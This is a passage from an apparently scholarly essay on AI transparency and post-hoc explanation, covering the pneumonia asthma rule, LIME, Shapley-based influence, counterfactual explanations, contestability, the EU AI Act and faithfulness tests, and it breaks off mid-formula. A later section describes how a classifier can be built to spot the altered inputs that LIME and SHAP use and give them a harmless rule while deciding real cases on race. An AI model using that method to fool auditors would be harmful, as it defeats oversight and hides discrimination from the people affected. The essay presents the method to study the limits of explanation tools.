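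Creel's example of a gain in run transparency alone is DeepDream, a Google visualisation tool. Researchers wanted to know which features an image-recognition network used to label a picture "dumbbell". They started with random noise and altered it repeatedly, each time keeping the change that made the network rate it as more like a dumbbell. The resulting pictures showed dumbbells with pieces of arm attached. The researchers suspected that the network had been trained only on pictures of dumbbells with someone holding them. Creel thinks they would probably not have discovered this from the network's correct answers alone. They still could not easily tell which neurons to change, and researchers usually deal with such problems by retraining the network on better pictures. The discovery was real, but calling it run transparency is a little odd, since the pictures reveal a general tendency of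 the network and not what happened in one run.

The example also raises the question of who decides what counts as an error. An arm is a useful clue that the object in a photograph is a dumbbell, but the researchers called it a mistake because they already had a view about what a dumbbell is. Creel points out that detecting artifacts depends on such judgements, so looking inside a system does not by itself settle whether it is working properly.

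If the three kinds are independent, achieving one does not guarantee the others. Humphreys had expected that breaking a model into steps would also let people understand the whole. Lenhard and Winsberg wanted to know which component is responsible for a model's success or failure. Creel shows why knowing this is not enough, using a model Ray Fair published in 1978 in which a strong economy gets the ruling party re-elected. The model's successful predictions can be attributed to one factor, the economy, but the model does not explain how a strong economy wins votes.

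### The asthma rule

A study of pneumonia is probably the best case for transparency, because it exposed a fault that could have killed people and that an ordinary accuracy test would not have caught. In the mid-1990s a large American project tried using machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe what happened and revisit some of the data in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015).

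Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each fact about the patient a fixed weight. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

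The project also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. But if a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the care that had lowered these patients' risk.

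The researchers reasoned that if the rule-based method had found this pattern, the neural networks had surely found it too. They knew several ways to fix the networks for asthma, such as retraining them without asthmatic patients. They worried more about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, and a network would therefore recommend sending them home. They chose logistic regression despite its lower accuracy. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

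Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues tried to get readability and accuracy together. They used a dataset of 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) had died, with 46 facts about each patient. They trained their model on 9,847 of the patients and tested it on the other 4,352. The model has this form:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline. Each xⱼ is a fact about the patient, such as age, and fⱼ is a curve that gives the points this fact adds to or subtracts from the risk. The last sum is for pairs of facts that matter in combination, such as age and cancer. Because the model only adds these terms, a doctor can look at each curve separately and see exactly what it contributes. One extra point more than doubles the odds of death, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one point.

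The finished model had 56 terms, few enough for a person to look through. It was also slightly more accurate on this problem than three alternatives, with an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 and 0.849 for two methods that are much harder to read.

The asthma pattern appeared again, but this time anyone could remove it by deleting one term or redrawing one graph. Caruana and colleagues also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, which nobody on the original project had noticed. They suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, get care earlier and more aggressively. The strange shape of the heart rate graph led them to discover that the data contained no recorded rates between 40 and 120. The entry was 0 for 91% of patients, which meant that staff had either not measured the rate or assumed it was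 normal.

The usual accuracy test would not have revealed the problem with asthma. The test patients came from the same dataset as the training patients, and the asthmatics among them had presumably received the same intensive care. A model that treated asthma as protective would therefore tend to score better than one that did not. The error would appear only when hospitals started acting on the predictions.

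The researchers could also have found the asthma pattern by inventing pairs of patients who were identical except for asthma, giving both to the neural network and comparing the predictions. This doesn't require looking inside the network, but someone has to think of asking about asthma. With the readable model, people can see the graph for asthma whether or not they suspected a problem.

Reading the rule was also not enough by itself. The researchers recognised it as unsafe because they knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. A false pattern that looked medically plausible could have gone unnoticed. Caruana and colleagues warn that their graphs show correlations, not causes. For example, the risk in their model jumps at ages 67 and 86. They suggest that retirement might explain the jump at 67 and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, but they could not rule out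 that the jump at 86 was an artifact of the model.

Larger models are also harder to read. The same paper uses a model with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients will return to hospital within 30 days, but it examines only the six most important terms for each of three patients. A doctor can still see why this model gives a particular patient a high risk, but checking the whole model for another asthma rule would be a very large job.

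### Does anyone hold the view that Durán rejects?

In the pneumonia study, people looked inside a model and found a reason to distrust it. An inspection that finds no faults can also be a reason to trust a model, but only to the extent that the inspector would have noticed a fault if there had been one. Durán's definition of the transparency view leaves out this condition.

The definition has two conditions. Someone or something must show the "path-dependency" of the output, meaning how it resulted from the steps of the algorithm, and the person must have reasons to believe that the output did come about that way. The person is justified in believing the output "just in case" both conditions hold. Philosophers use "just in case" to mean "if and only if", so this definition makes transparency both necessary and sufficient for justified belief.

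The asthma rule is a counterexample to the claim that knowing how a system reached its output is sufficient to justify believing that output. Suppose a doctor reads the rule and confirms that the program applied it to her asthmatic patient. She knows how the program reached its output and has good reasons for believing it worked that way, so the definition implies that she is justified in believing her patient is at low risk. But the researchers in the 1990s valued readable models because reading this rule gave them grounds to reject it. Defenders of transparency would presumably agree with the researchers rather than accept what the definition implies.

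One of Durán's own examples suggests a better version. An AI system called BenevolentAI searched biomedical data and picked out baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Its users can see the graph of relationships between drugs, genes and diseases that it drew on. The graph shows that baricitinib acts on a protein the virus needs to get into cells and on other proteins involved in the disease, whereas some rival drugs act only on the protein needed for entry. A researcher who follows the graph learns how the system arrived at the drug and also gets biological reasons to think the drug might work.

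We could therefore add a third condition, that the steps are good grounds for the output by the standards of the field. Humphreys asked for something similar when he required the steps to be methodologically acceptable. Under this condition, the doctor who applies the asthma rule is no longer justified. But we then have to explain what justifies belief in the steps, and Durán's regress objection starts from that question.

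The researchers in the 1990s came close to treating transparency as necessary, at least when a mistake could cost lives. Creel makes the weaker claim that transparency is valuable and that people often need it. She grants that a system's record of success "will certainly be important in evaluating it", and she argues that any one of her three kinds of transparency can improve people's position. Her claim would stand even if Durán's definition were refuted. To refute Creel, a critic would have to show that any reason for belief or doubt that people get from looking inside a system could be got as easily from outside, and the pneumonia case makes that hard to believe.

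### Transparency in European guidelines and law

Transparency is one of seven requirements for trustworthy AI in the guidelines that the European Commission's expert group published in 2019. It covers keeping records of the data and methods behind a system, explaining the system's decisions and telling people about its limits. Accuracy comes under a separate requirement. The expert group conceded that people cannot always explain why a model gave a particular output. For such "black box" systems, it suggested other measures, such as audits and clear information about what the system can do.

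The EU's 2024 AI Act turned some of these ideas into legal duties. The European Commission explains in *AI Act* that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, so it is hard to assess whether the system unfairly disadvantaged someone, for instance in hiring. An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has since postponed several duties. Delays in preparing technical standards were one of the reasons, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

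| Duty | What people learn | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 50 | That they are dealing with an AI system, or that AI generated certain content | 2 August 2026, but 2 December 2026 for marking content from systems already on the market before August |
| Article 13, for uses such as hiring, education and credit | How to interpret a high-risk system's output and use it properly | 2 December 2027 |
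| Article 13, for regulated products such as medical devices | The same | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | The role that a high-risk system played in a decision about them, and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 on paper |

Article 50 is about disclosure. A label that identifies a picture as AI-generated doesn't show the viewer how the system produced it. Article 13 comes closer to the transparency that Creel and Durán discuss, because providers must design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output. But much of the information providers must supply is about accuracy and known limitations, and they have to describe a system's ability to explain its outputs only where applicable.

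Article 86, the right to an explanation, applies from the general date of 2 August 2026, because the amended list of dates reprinted in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* makes no exception for it. But the right depends on the system being high-risk, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk for uses such as hiring do not apply until December 2027, so people will probably find the right difficult to use until then.

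If the mole classifier counts as a medical device, its manufacturer has until August 2028 to comply with Article 13. The doctor would then be entitled to information about how accurate the classifier is and when it tends to fail, but not necessarily to an explanation of why it labelled this mole malignant. The patient would probably have no right to an explanation under Article 86 either, because that article covers a separate list of uses, such as hiring and credit, not medical devices as such.

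## What do explanation methods explain?

Suppose the classifier's manufacturer wants to tell the doctor why this mole got the label "malignant". Its engineers cannot find the reason by inspecting the network, so they would have to use a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for the output after the network has produced it. Computer scientists in the field of explainable AI have developed many such methods.

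Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, borrow a distinction from the computer scientists Biran and McKeown. An explanation describes how a system arrived at its prediction, while a justification gives reasons to believe that the prediction is correct. The methods below are meant to provide explanations. They can help the doctor decide what to believe only if learning how the network got from the photograph to the label gives her some reason to accept or doubt the label.

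### LIME

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", is one of the most influential methods. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any classifier without looking inside. It builds a surrogate model, a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one, but only for inputs close to the one that needs explaining. It works as follows:

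1. Divide the input into parts that people recognise, such as the words in a text or patches of an image.
2. Make many altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts removed. In an image, LIME greys out the patches.
3. Run the complex model on every copy and record its outputs.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
5. Fit a simple model to the weighted results, usually a sum in which each part has a fixed number of points.

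Formally, the explanation of an input x is the simple model that solves

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the complex model and G is the set of simple models under consideration. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite for any model that uses more than K parts, so K is the maximum length of the explanation. L measures how badly g imitates f near x:

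L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))², where πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Each z is an altered copy of the original, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which parts remain. D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows.

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that predicts flu. LIME shows the doctor that the patient's sneezing and headache count towards flu and that the absence of fatigue counts against it. Their paper gives no figures, so the following numbers are made up. Suppose the complex model gives the patient a 0.65 probability of flu. LIME normally draws thousands of copies at random, but with three facts there are only eight possible copies, so we can use each once. We let each missing fact halve a copy's weight, which is what the formula gives if D² is the number of missing facts and σ²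 is about 1.44.

| Facts left in the record | Weight | Complex model's probability of flu | Simple model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneeze, headache, no fatigue | 1 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Sneeze, headache | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Sneeze, no fatigue | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Headache, no fatigue | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Sneeze | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Headache | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| No fatigue | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.08 |
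| None | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

The best-fitting simple model, with a constant term that the published formula leaves out, is

estimate = 0.12 + 0.40 × sneeze + 0.30 × headache − 0.20 × no fatigue

where each fact counts as 1 if it is in the record and 0 if it is not. The doctor would see the last three numbers, probably as a bar chart.

The 0.40 for sneezing is an average. In the complex model, sneezing adds 0.50 to the probability of flu if the patient also has a headache, but only 0.20 if not. Copies with a headache carry twice the weight, so the average is (2 × 0.50 + 0.20) / 3 = 0.40. This is a fair summary, but sneezing does not have that effect in any actual record, and the bar chart does not show that the two symptoms reinforce each other.

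The simple model is also less accurate for records less like the patient's. It is off by 0.03 for the full record and by 0.13 for the empty one, and it estimates a probability below zero for a record that contains only "no fatigue".

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two such limits. If the complex model is very irregular even close to the input, no simple sum will match it, though LIME can measure and report the mismatch on its own samples. The choice of parts can also make the right explanation impossible to express. For example, if a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, greying out patches will not reveal this.

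LIME can nevertheless expose faults that an accuracy test misses. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell forum posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it got 94% of the test posts right. LIME's explanations listed words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. On new web pages about the two subjects, the classifier got only 57.3% right, little better than guessing. A version trained without many of these words did worse on the forum posts (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone choosing by test score would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

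They also deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and then showed the same predictions with LIME's explanations. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25.

As with the asthma rule, the explanations in both cases gave people a reason for distrust. It is less clear when an explanation should make people trust an output. Ribeiro and colleagues describe an image network that labelled an acoustic guitar "electric guitar". LIME highlighted the fretboard, and they say this explanation increases trust in the network because the mistake is reasonable. That may be a good reason to think well of the network in general, but someone who believed this label because of the highlighted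 fretboard would have believed something false.

### Quantitative Input Influence

LIME explains an output by removing parts of the input, but a lender's model can't score an applicant whose age or income is missing. In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, Datta, Sen and Zick instead measure how much an input mattered by replacing it with values drawn at random from the population and seeing how much the outcome changes.

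Suppose a lender's model refuses credit to Mr X, who is 25 and earns $20,000. The model approves only people who are at least 30 and earn at least $30,000. Half the population meets the age condition and half meets the income condition, independently of each other. If we replace only Mr X's age with that of a random person, the model always refuses him because of his income. If we replace only his income, it always refuses him because of his age. Neither input has any influence on its own. But if we replace both, the model approves him a quarter of the time.

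The method therefore also measures the joint influence of sets of inputs, here 0.25 for age and income together. To divide this influence between them, we can average what each adds when changed first and when changed second. Age adds 0 when changed first and 0.25 when changed second, so its share is 0.125, and income gets the same. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP, a popular rival to LIME, also uses it.

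Replacing inputs separately also helps when inputs are correlated. If most people under 30 rent their homes, the lender will refuse many renters, and Mr X may suspect that it refused him for renting. But replacing his housing status alone never changes the decision, so housing status has zero influence. One drawback is that random replacement can create people who do not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job, and how a model treats them may have little bearing on how it treats real applicants.

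### Scientific models and everyday explanations

LIME's simple sum is an approximation, not an explanation in the usual sense. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare it to a scientific model, which is used because the full system is too complicated. Newtonian physics, for example, is good enough for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Engineers can rely on it because they know roughly where it fails. Someone who receives a LIME explanation usually doesn't know where it fails, and Mittelstadt and colleagues think the explanation is then "at best" incomprehensible and "at worst" misleading.

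They give an example from Tim Miller, a computer scientist who reviewed research on how people explain things. Suppose I think an insect is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. If I learn that it has three wings, I will assume it lost one and still think it is a bee. If I learn that it has two, I may decide it is a fly. I will call it a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings. No single number expresses how much the wings matter to my belief, because this depends on how many are missing and on the number of legs. A method that gives each feature one number must leave this out, as LIME did with sneezing and headaches.

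The numbers also depend on choices with no obviously right option. To find out whether part of a photograph matters, a method must replace it with something. If it uses grey, parts that were already grey will seem unimportant. If it uses a blurred version, colour will seem unimportant because blurring preserves it. Methods also differ in how much weight they give to copies close to the original, and Mittelstadt and colleagues see no general reason to prefer one weighting to another. Two explanations of the label "malignant" could therefore highlight different parts of the mole even if both were calculated correctly.

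Even a good local explanation covers only the case at hand, so it does not show that the model as a whole is trustworthy. A surrogate can still be valuable to experts who know its limits, because they can use it to explore what would happen if the input were different. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, describes surrogates as tools from which people can derive explanations. On this view, LIME gives the doctor a tool, and she has to derive the explanation herself.

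Miller's review found that the explanations people give each other have three features that such methods mostly lack:

- **They are contrastive.** People ask why one thing happened instead of another. The patient wants to know why the mole is "malignant" and not "benign".
- **They are selective.** People pick one or two causes out of very many, according to what the listener needs and does not already know.
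- **They are social.** People explain things in conversation, and the listener can ask questions and object.

A method with these features would give explanations that are easier to understand, but not necessarily more honest. An explainer who selects causes has power over what the listener notices. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that a company could offer a reasonable-sounding cause to discourage people from challenging a decision. They therefore want explanations that people can argue with.

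### Counterfactual explanations

The alternative that Mittelstadt and colleagues favour is a statement such as "if your income had been $40,000, you would have got the loan". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed these counterfactual explanations in 2017. To find one, a computer searches for an altered input c that is as close as possible to the real input x but gets the desired output T:

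argmin over c, max over λ of [ λ(f(c) − T)² + d(c, x) ]

The first term is zero when the model f outputs exactly T for c. Otherwise it grows without limit as λ increases, so the search has to end at an input that reaches the target. Among the inputs that do, minimizing the second term selects the one at the smallest distance d from the original.

Suppose a lender calculates a score by taking an applicant's income in thousands of dollars and subtracting half their debt, also in thousands. It lends to anyone who scores at least 30. An applicant with an income of $35,000 and a debt of $20,000 scores 25. She would have reached 30 with $5,000 more income or $10,000 less debt. If d adds up the changes in dollars, the method will report the change in income. But if d treats a dollar of extra income as three times as hard to obtain as a dollar of debt reduction, the change in income counts as $15,000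 and the change in debt as $10,000, so the method will report the change in debt. Both explanations are true, and the choice of d determines which one the applicant receives.

Counterfactual explanations avoid the main problem with surrogates because they come from running the lender's model itself, not an approximation of it, on an altered input. They therefore state facts about what the model would have done. They are also contrastive, and short enough for most people to understand.

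A counterfactual explanation gives only one fact about how a classifier reached its label. If a small change to the border of a photographed mole would have changed the label to "benign", the doctor learns that the label depended on the border, which is useful if she knows whether such borders are associated with melanoma. She does not learn how much the colour mattered, or whether the classifier treats borders sensibly in other photographs.

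*SIDEs* (Sullivan 2024) lists the three purposes that Wachter and colleagues claimed for counterfactuals: helping people understand why a model reached a decision, giving them grounds to contest it, and telling them what to change to get a different decision next time. The last, known as recourse, has little to do with whether the original output was right. An applicant who pays off her debt in response to an explanation takes the lender's rule as given. Contesting a decision is closer to the doctor's problem, because it requires evidence that this particular output is wrong.

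### Contesting a decision

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, examine whether counterfactuals provide such evidence. They call a decision contestable when the person it affects has information that they can use as grounds for demanding that it be revoked. It is enough for the information to show a serious possibility of error, so that someone ought to review the decision, even if it does not prove that the decision was wrong.

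Counterfactuals sometimes meet this standard. Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, was at the centre of a discrimination lawsuit over hiring software that used personality tests. One relevant counterfactual is that he would have got an interview if he had scored better on the test. This would not be enough on its own, because Behm would also have to show that his illness caused the low score and was irrelevant to the work. But a counterfactual like "if you had been white, you would have got an interview" might be enough without further evidence.

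Choosing the right counterfactual is difficult because many are usually true at once, which Huang and Grote call the Rashomon problem. In one of their examples, a model would have hired Kenji if he had had another year of experience, and it would also have hired him if he had been white. A method that looks for the smallest change may report only the year of experience, which gives Kenji something to work on but no reason to complain. An employer who wants to avoid complaints can deliberately choose the harmless counterfactual.

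Checking every possibility soon requires many tests. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if we change only her race or only her sex, but accept her if we change both. To rule out discrimination, we have to test the combinations as well. With three protected characteristics and one alternative for each, there are seven counterfactuals to check, and with ten there are 1,023.

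Another of their cases concerns belief more directly. A hospital's model with a good record predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual explanation is that the model would not have predicted this if he ate meat or other animal products. This looks sensible, because vegan diets often contain less iron and iron deficiency causes fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. If the model is 95% accurate, he now has a specific reason to think he is among the 5% it gets wrong.

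This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only a system's record matters. The record gives Yaojun a reason to believe the prediction, but the explanation gives him a stronger reason to doubt it. But he sees this only because he knows about vegan diets, iron and thalassemia. Without that knowledge, the same counterfactual would probably have made him more confident in a false prediction.

Some errors can be found much more simply. A bank's system rejects Aisha's mortgage application because her file contains the wrong ratio of debt to income. A counterfactual could reveal the error if it included the ratio, since she would notice that her real ratio was already low enough. But the bank could just show her the file and ask whether it is correct.

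Huang and Grote conclude that a single counterfactual chosen by the decision-maker is a poor basis for contesting decisions. They propose letting people ask the model several of their own "what if" questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the subject. The number of questions would need a limit, because someone who asked enough of them might reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people.

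### Must post-hoc explanations be wrong?

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong". If a simple model used as an explanation matched the complex one perfectly, we could use the simple model instead. So if we still need the complex model, the simple one must differ from it somewhere. Rudin concluded that people should stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to follow directly. An interpretable model is its own explanation, so the explanation can't misrepresent the model.

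This proposal would lead to more errors if interpretable models were always less accurate, but Rudin denies that they are. The pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues supports her, since it was readable and slightly more accurate than the less readable alternatives. Her claim is harder to defend for models that classify photographs. Fleisher (2022) notes in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* that many developers see a significant advantage for neural networks in tasks such as visual recognition and translation. If no readable model can match the mole classifier's accuracy, following Rudin's advice would mean missing some melanomas.

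The argument that explanations must be wrong shows only that a surrogate must differ from the original somewhere, not that it must differ near this patient. LIME's surrogate could match the complex model on every similar case and fail only on cases that nobody is asking about. But matching outputs would not establish that the explanation is right. If every photograph of a malignant mole also contained a ruler, a surrogate that used the ruler would give the same labels as a network that used the border.

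Fleisher calls the broader worry the rationalization objection. Babic and colleagues, writing about medicine in 2021, called post-hoc explanations "fool's gold" because they give doctors a false impression of understanding. In Fleisher's reconstruction of the argument, a surrogate probably does not provide much understanding because it computes a different function from the black box and does not always give the same output.

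Fleisher accepts the claims about surrogates but denies that they prevent understanding, because the same claims are true of many good scientific models. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas as if its molecules took up no space and did not attract each other. No such molecules exist, yet students who learn the law come to understand something about gases. Biologists explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours with a model that assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These deliberate falsehoods are called idealisations. Fleisher argues that they make the model simple enough to understand, mark certain factors as unimportant, and isolate the pattern that people want to know about.

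LIME does the same things. Its sum of a few terms is easy to follow, its greyed-out patches mark the parts of a photograph that made little difference, and it covers small changes to a loan application, which are the ones applicants most want to know about. Fleisher therefore takes the resemblance between surrogates and scientific models as a reason to think that surrogates can explain much to ordinary people, while Mittelstadt and colleagues took the same resemblance as a reason for doubt.

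The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that approximations can explain things to people who know their limits, and the ideal gas law is useful largely because physicists know when it fails. Engineers can run a network on as many new inputs as they like, so they could learn the limits of a LIME explanation more easily than scientists learn those of most theories, but a doctor who sees only a highlighted photograph has not learned them. Fleisher also defends surrogates only in principle and concedes that successful uses may be rare at present, partly because LIME and SHAP often identify different features as important.

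Fleisher's conclusion is also about understanding the system, and understanding it may or may not lead someone to believe its output. LIME helped the graduate students better understand the husky classifier, and most of those who had trusted it no longer did.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) offers another defence, for machine learning in science. Human experts often cannot describe how they reach their judgements, and the reasons they give afterwards may not match what they paid attention to. We accept their judgements anyway, so Oh thinks we can accept approximate explanations of AI if we state their limits and test the resulting ideas by experiment. But if experts often explain their judgements inaccurately, it seems to be their track record that justifies our trust in them. The comparison supports judging AI by its reliability at least as much as it supports using post-hoc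 explanations.

### Telling idealisation from deception

Fleisher shows that a false explanation can be good, but we still need to know which false explanations are good. Sullivan compares the ideal gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute built in 2021. To save computation, the institute assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The model therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the institute later removed the assumption. Both models contained deliberate falsehoods, but the Dutch one distorted something that affected the answer.

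Sullivan judges an explanation by its purpose, the kind of idealisation that suits that purpose, the rule for deciding whether the idealisation has succeeded, and whether the people who receive the explanation understand its limits. An explanation fails if these do not fit together. For example, an applicant's race may have made the biggest difference to a lender's decision, but because she cannot change it, a method designed for recourse will leave it out and suggest that she pay off her debt. This is acceptable as advice, but deceptive if the lender presents it as the reason for the decision.

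Recourse also depends on facts about the world that may not be in the model. For example, a loan applicant who earns more will probably save more too. Advice to the applicant has to account for that link, but an explanation of what the lender's model did can leave it out if the model treats income and savings as unrelated.

Sullivan applies to LIME a standard from the philosopher Michael Strevens, on which an idealisation may distort only what makes no difference. She considers three ways of turning this into a rule. The first requires the surrogate to give the same output as the black box for every input. LIME and SHAP fail this, and even the best method in one comparison reached only about 85% agreement. The second applies to a single decision, and requires that removing any combination of the features the explanation treats as irrelevant doesn't change the black box's decision. The third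 relaxes either of these rules, so that it only has to hold with a high enough probability. Sullivan thinks this could be enough for engineers debugging a model, but perhaps not for people who want the actual reason for a decision.

The flu example shows that whether an explanation can leave out a fact depends on whether we count a change in probability as a difference, or only a change in diagnosis. Suppose the complex model diagnoses flu whenever the probability is above 0.5, and that LIME may use only two facts. It will keep sneezing and headache and drop "no fatigue". This shorter surrogate gives the same diagnosis as the complex model for all eight records. Removing "no fatigue" from the patient's record also leaves the diagnosis unchanged, so the explanation passes all three rules. But removing it raises the probability of flu from 0.65 to 0.85. The explanation therefore omits the only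 evidence against flu, which matters to a doctor who wants to know how strongly to believe the diagnosis, but not to one who only wants to know what led to it.

Sullivan knew of no experiment that directly tested whether the supposedly irrelevant features can be removed in this way, though people have built classifiers that hide their most important feature from LIME and SHAP. Sullivan considers using several methods together as a remedy, as chemists use two incompatible models of how atoms bond. An attack designed to fool LIME did not work on SHAP, so a company would find it harder to fool both, although attacks designed for SHAP did affect LIME. Combining methods might suit engineers auditing a system. But somebody would still have to decide how to weigh conflicting explanations, and a doctor given three different accounts of the same mole may be more confused than if she had none.

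## Do explanations match what the model does?

Suppose LIME marks the border of the mole as the reason for the label "malignant", while SHAP marks a dark patch in the middle. Both explanations could look sensible to a doctor, but she needs to know whether either is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what the classifier did with this photograph.

It is hard to tell whether an explanation matches what the model does, because there is usually nothing to check it against. Engineers use tools like LIME because they don't already know how the network reached its label. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, call this the ground-truth problem.

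Asking people whether an explanation looks right does not show whether it matches what the model does. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, note that most experiments in the paper introducing layer-wise relevance propagation, a popular explanation method, demonstrated the visual quality of its pictures. But if a network recognises malignant moles by the ruler that dermatologists place next to them, people might judge an unfaithful picture that highlights the mole's border to be better than a faithful one that highlights the ruler.

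A faithful explanation also describes only the model. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a reliable model would not show that the world works as the model does. For example, an explanation could describe the asthma rule correctly even though the rule is dangerous.

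### Early tests

A saliency map marks the pixels that mattered most to a network's output. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues made such maps for trained networks and for networks with the same design but random numbers in place of the learned ones. A random network has learned nothing about the objects in a photograph, so its map should look different from a trained network's. According to Schuster and Boge, most methods produced strikingly similar maps for the two kinds of network. Some methods seem to have been tracing the edges in the photograph, which don't depend on the network. But maps based on plain gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly, did differ between the trained and random networks.

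Other researchers found the opposite fault. When they added the same amount to every pixel in a way that left the predictions identical, several kinds of saliency map still changed. Cynthia Rudin gave a simpler example. For one photograph of a dog, the map explaining "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map explaining "transverse flute". Someone who saw only the first map might conclude that the network had recognised the dog by its face.

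In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest company could fool LIME and SHAP. Both methods work by altering inputs, and the altered records often look odd, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. A lender could train a program to recognise odd records, then use race to decide on real applicants and a harmless rule for the artificial ones. LIME and SHAP would mostly test the harmless rule, so their explanations would leave out race even though it determined every real decision.

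An honest manufacturer would not build such a system, but a model can also respond differently to real and altered inputs by accident. A mole classifier that was never trained on photographs with grey patches may give strange results for them.

Schuster and Boge also cite research in which LIME and SHAP rarely gave matching explanations. This need not mean that one method is wrong. Mattioli and colleagues observe that explanations of a single decision are almost never unique, and that methods are based on different ideas of what an explanation is. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output into a sum of contributions from the pixels. Integrated Gradients, another way of making saliency maps, compares the input with a reference point such as a black image. Their pictures can differ because the methods measure different things. That is a fair defence, but it doesn't help a doctor who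 hasn't been told what each one measures.

### An impossibility theorem

Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that improving one large family of explanation methods cannot guarantee answers to certain questions about a model.

Their theorem applies to methods that give each input a number and meet two conditions, completeness and linearity. Completeness requires the numbers to add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output. Linearity requires that if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its explanation is the sum of their explanations. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. The theorem also assumes that the model could be any of a wide range of functions, as a neural network could.

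A model with a single input shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose a lender scores applicants on income alone, the average score is 0.5, and an applicant scores 0.7. Completeness requires the method to assign her income 0.2, the difference between her score and the average. Now suppose a slightly higher income would raise her score with one such lender but lower it with another, perhaps because the second lender's model treats incomes just above hers as a sign of fraud. Both models can give her 0.7 and have an average of 0.5, so she would get the same explanation from both and could not tell from it whether earning a little more would help.

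When there are several inputs, completeness fixes only the total, so the proof uses linearity to reach a similar result for each input separately. In the worst case, any rule that uses the numbers to predict whether slightly increasing an input would raise or lower the score does no better than a random guess. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the result to finding irrelevant features that a model relies on and to telling people how to get a different decision.

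The theorem concerns what SHAP can guarantee. It does not imply that SHAP is usually wrong about the networks people actually build, and it does not cover methods that break one of its conditions, as LIME generally does. Someone can also answer the applicant's question directly by running the model again with a slightly higher income. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model for that.

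### Two tests of consistency

Schuster and Boge propose a different response to the missing ground truth. Scientists often have more confidence in a result when several methods with different weaknesses agree on it, and the same could hold for explanations. Schuster and Boge set out two criteria.

Explanation method robustness is about a single method. It should give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different cases. If z₁ and z₂ are two inputs together with the model's outputs, X(z) is the explanation of z, and d′ and d measure the distance between cases and between explanations, then

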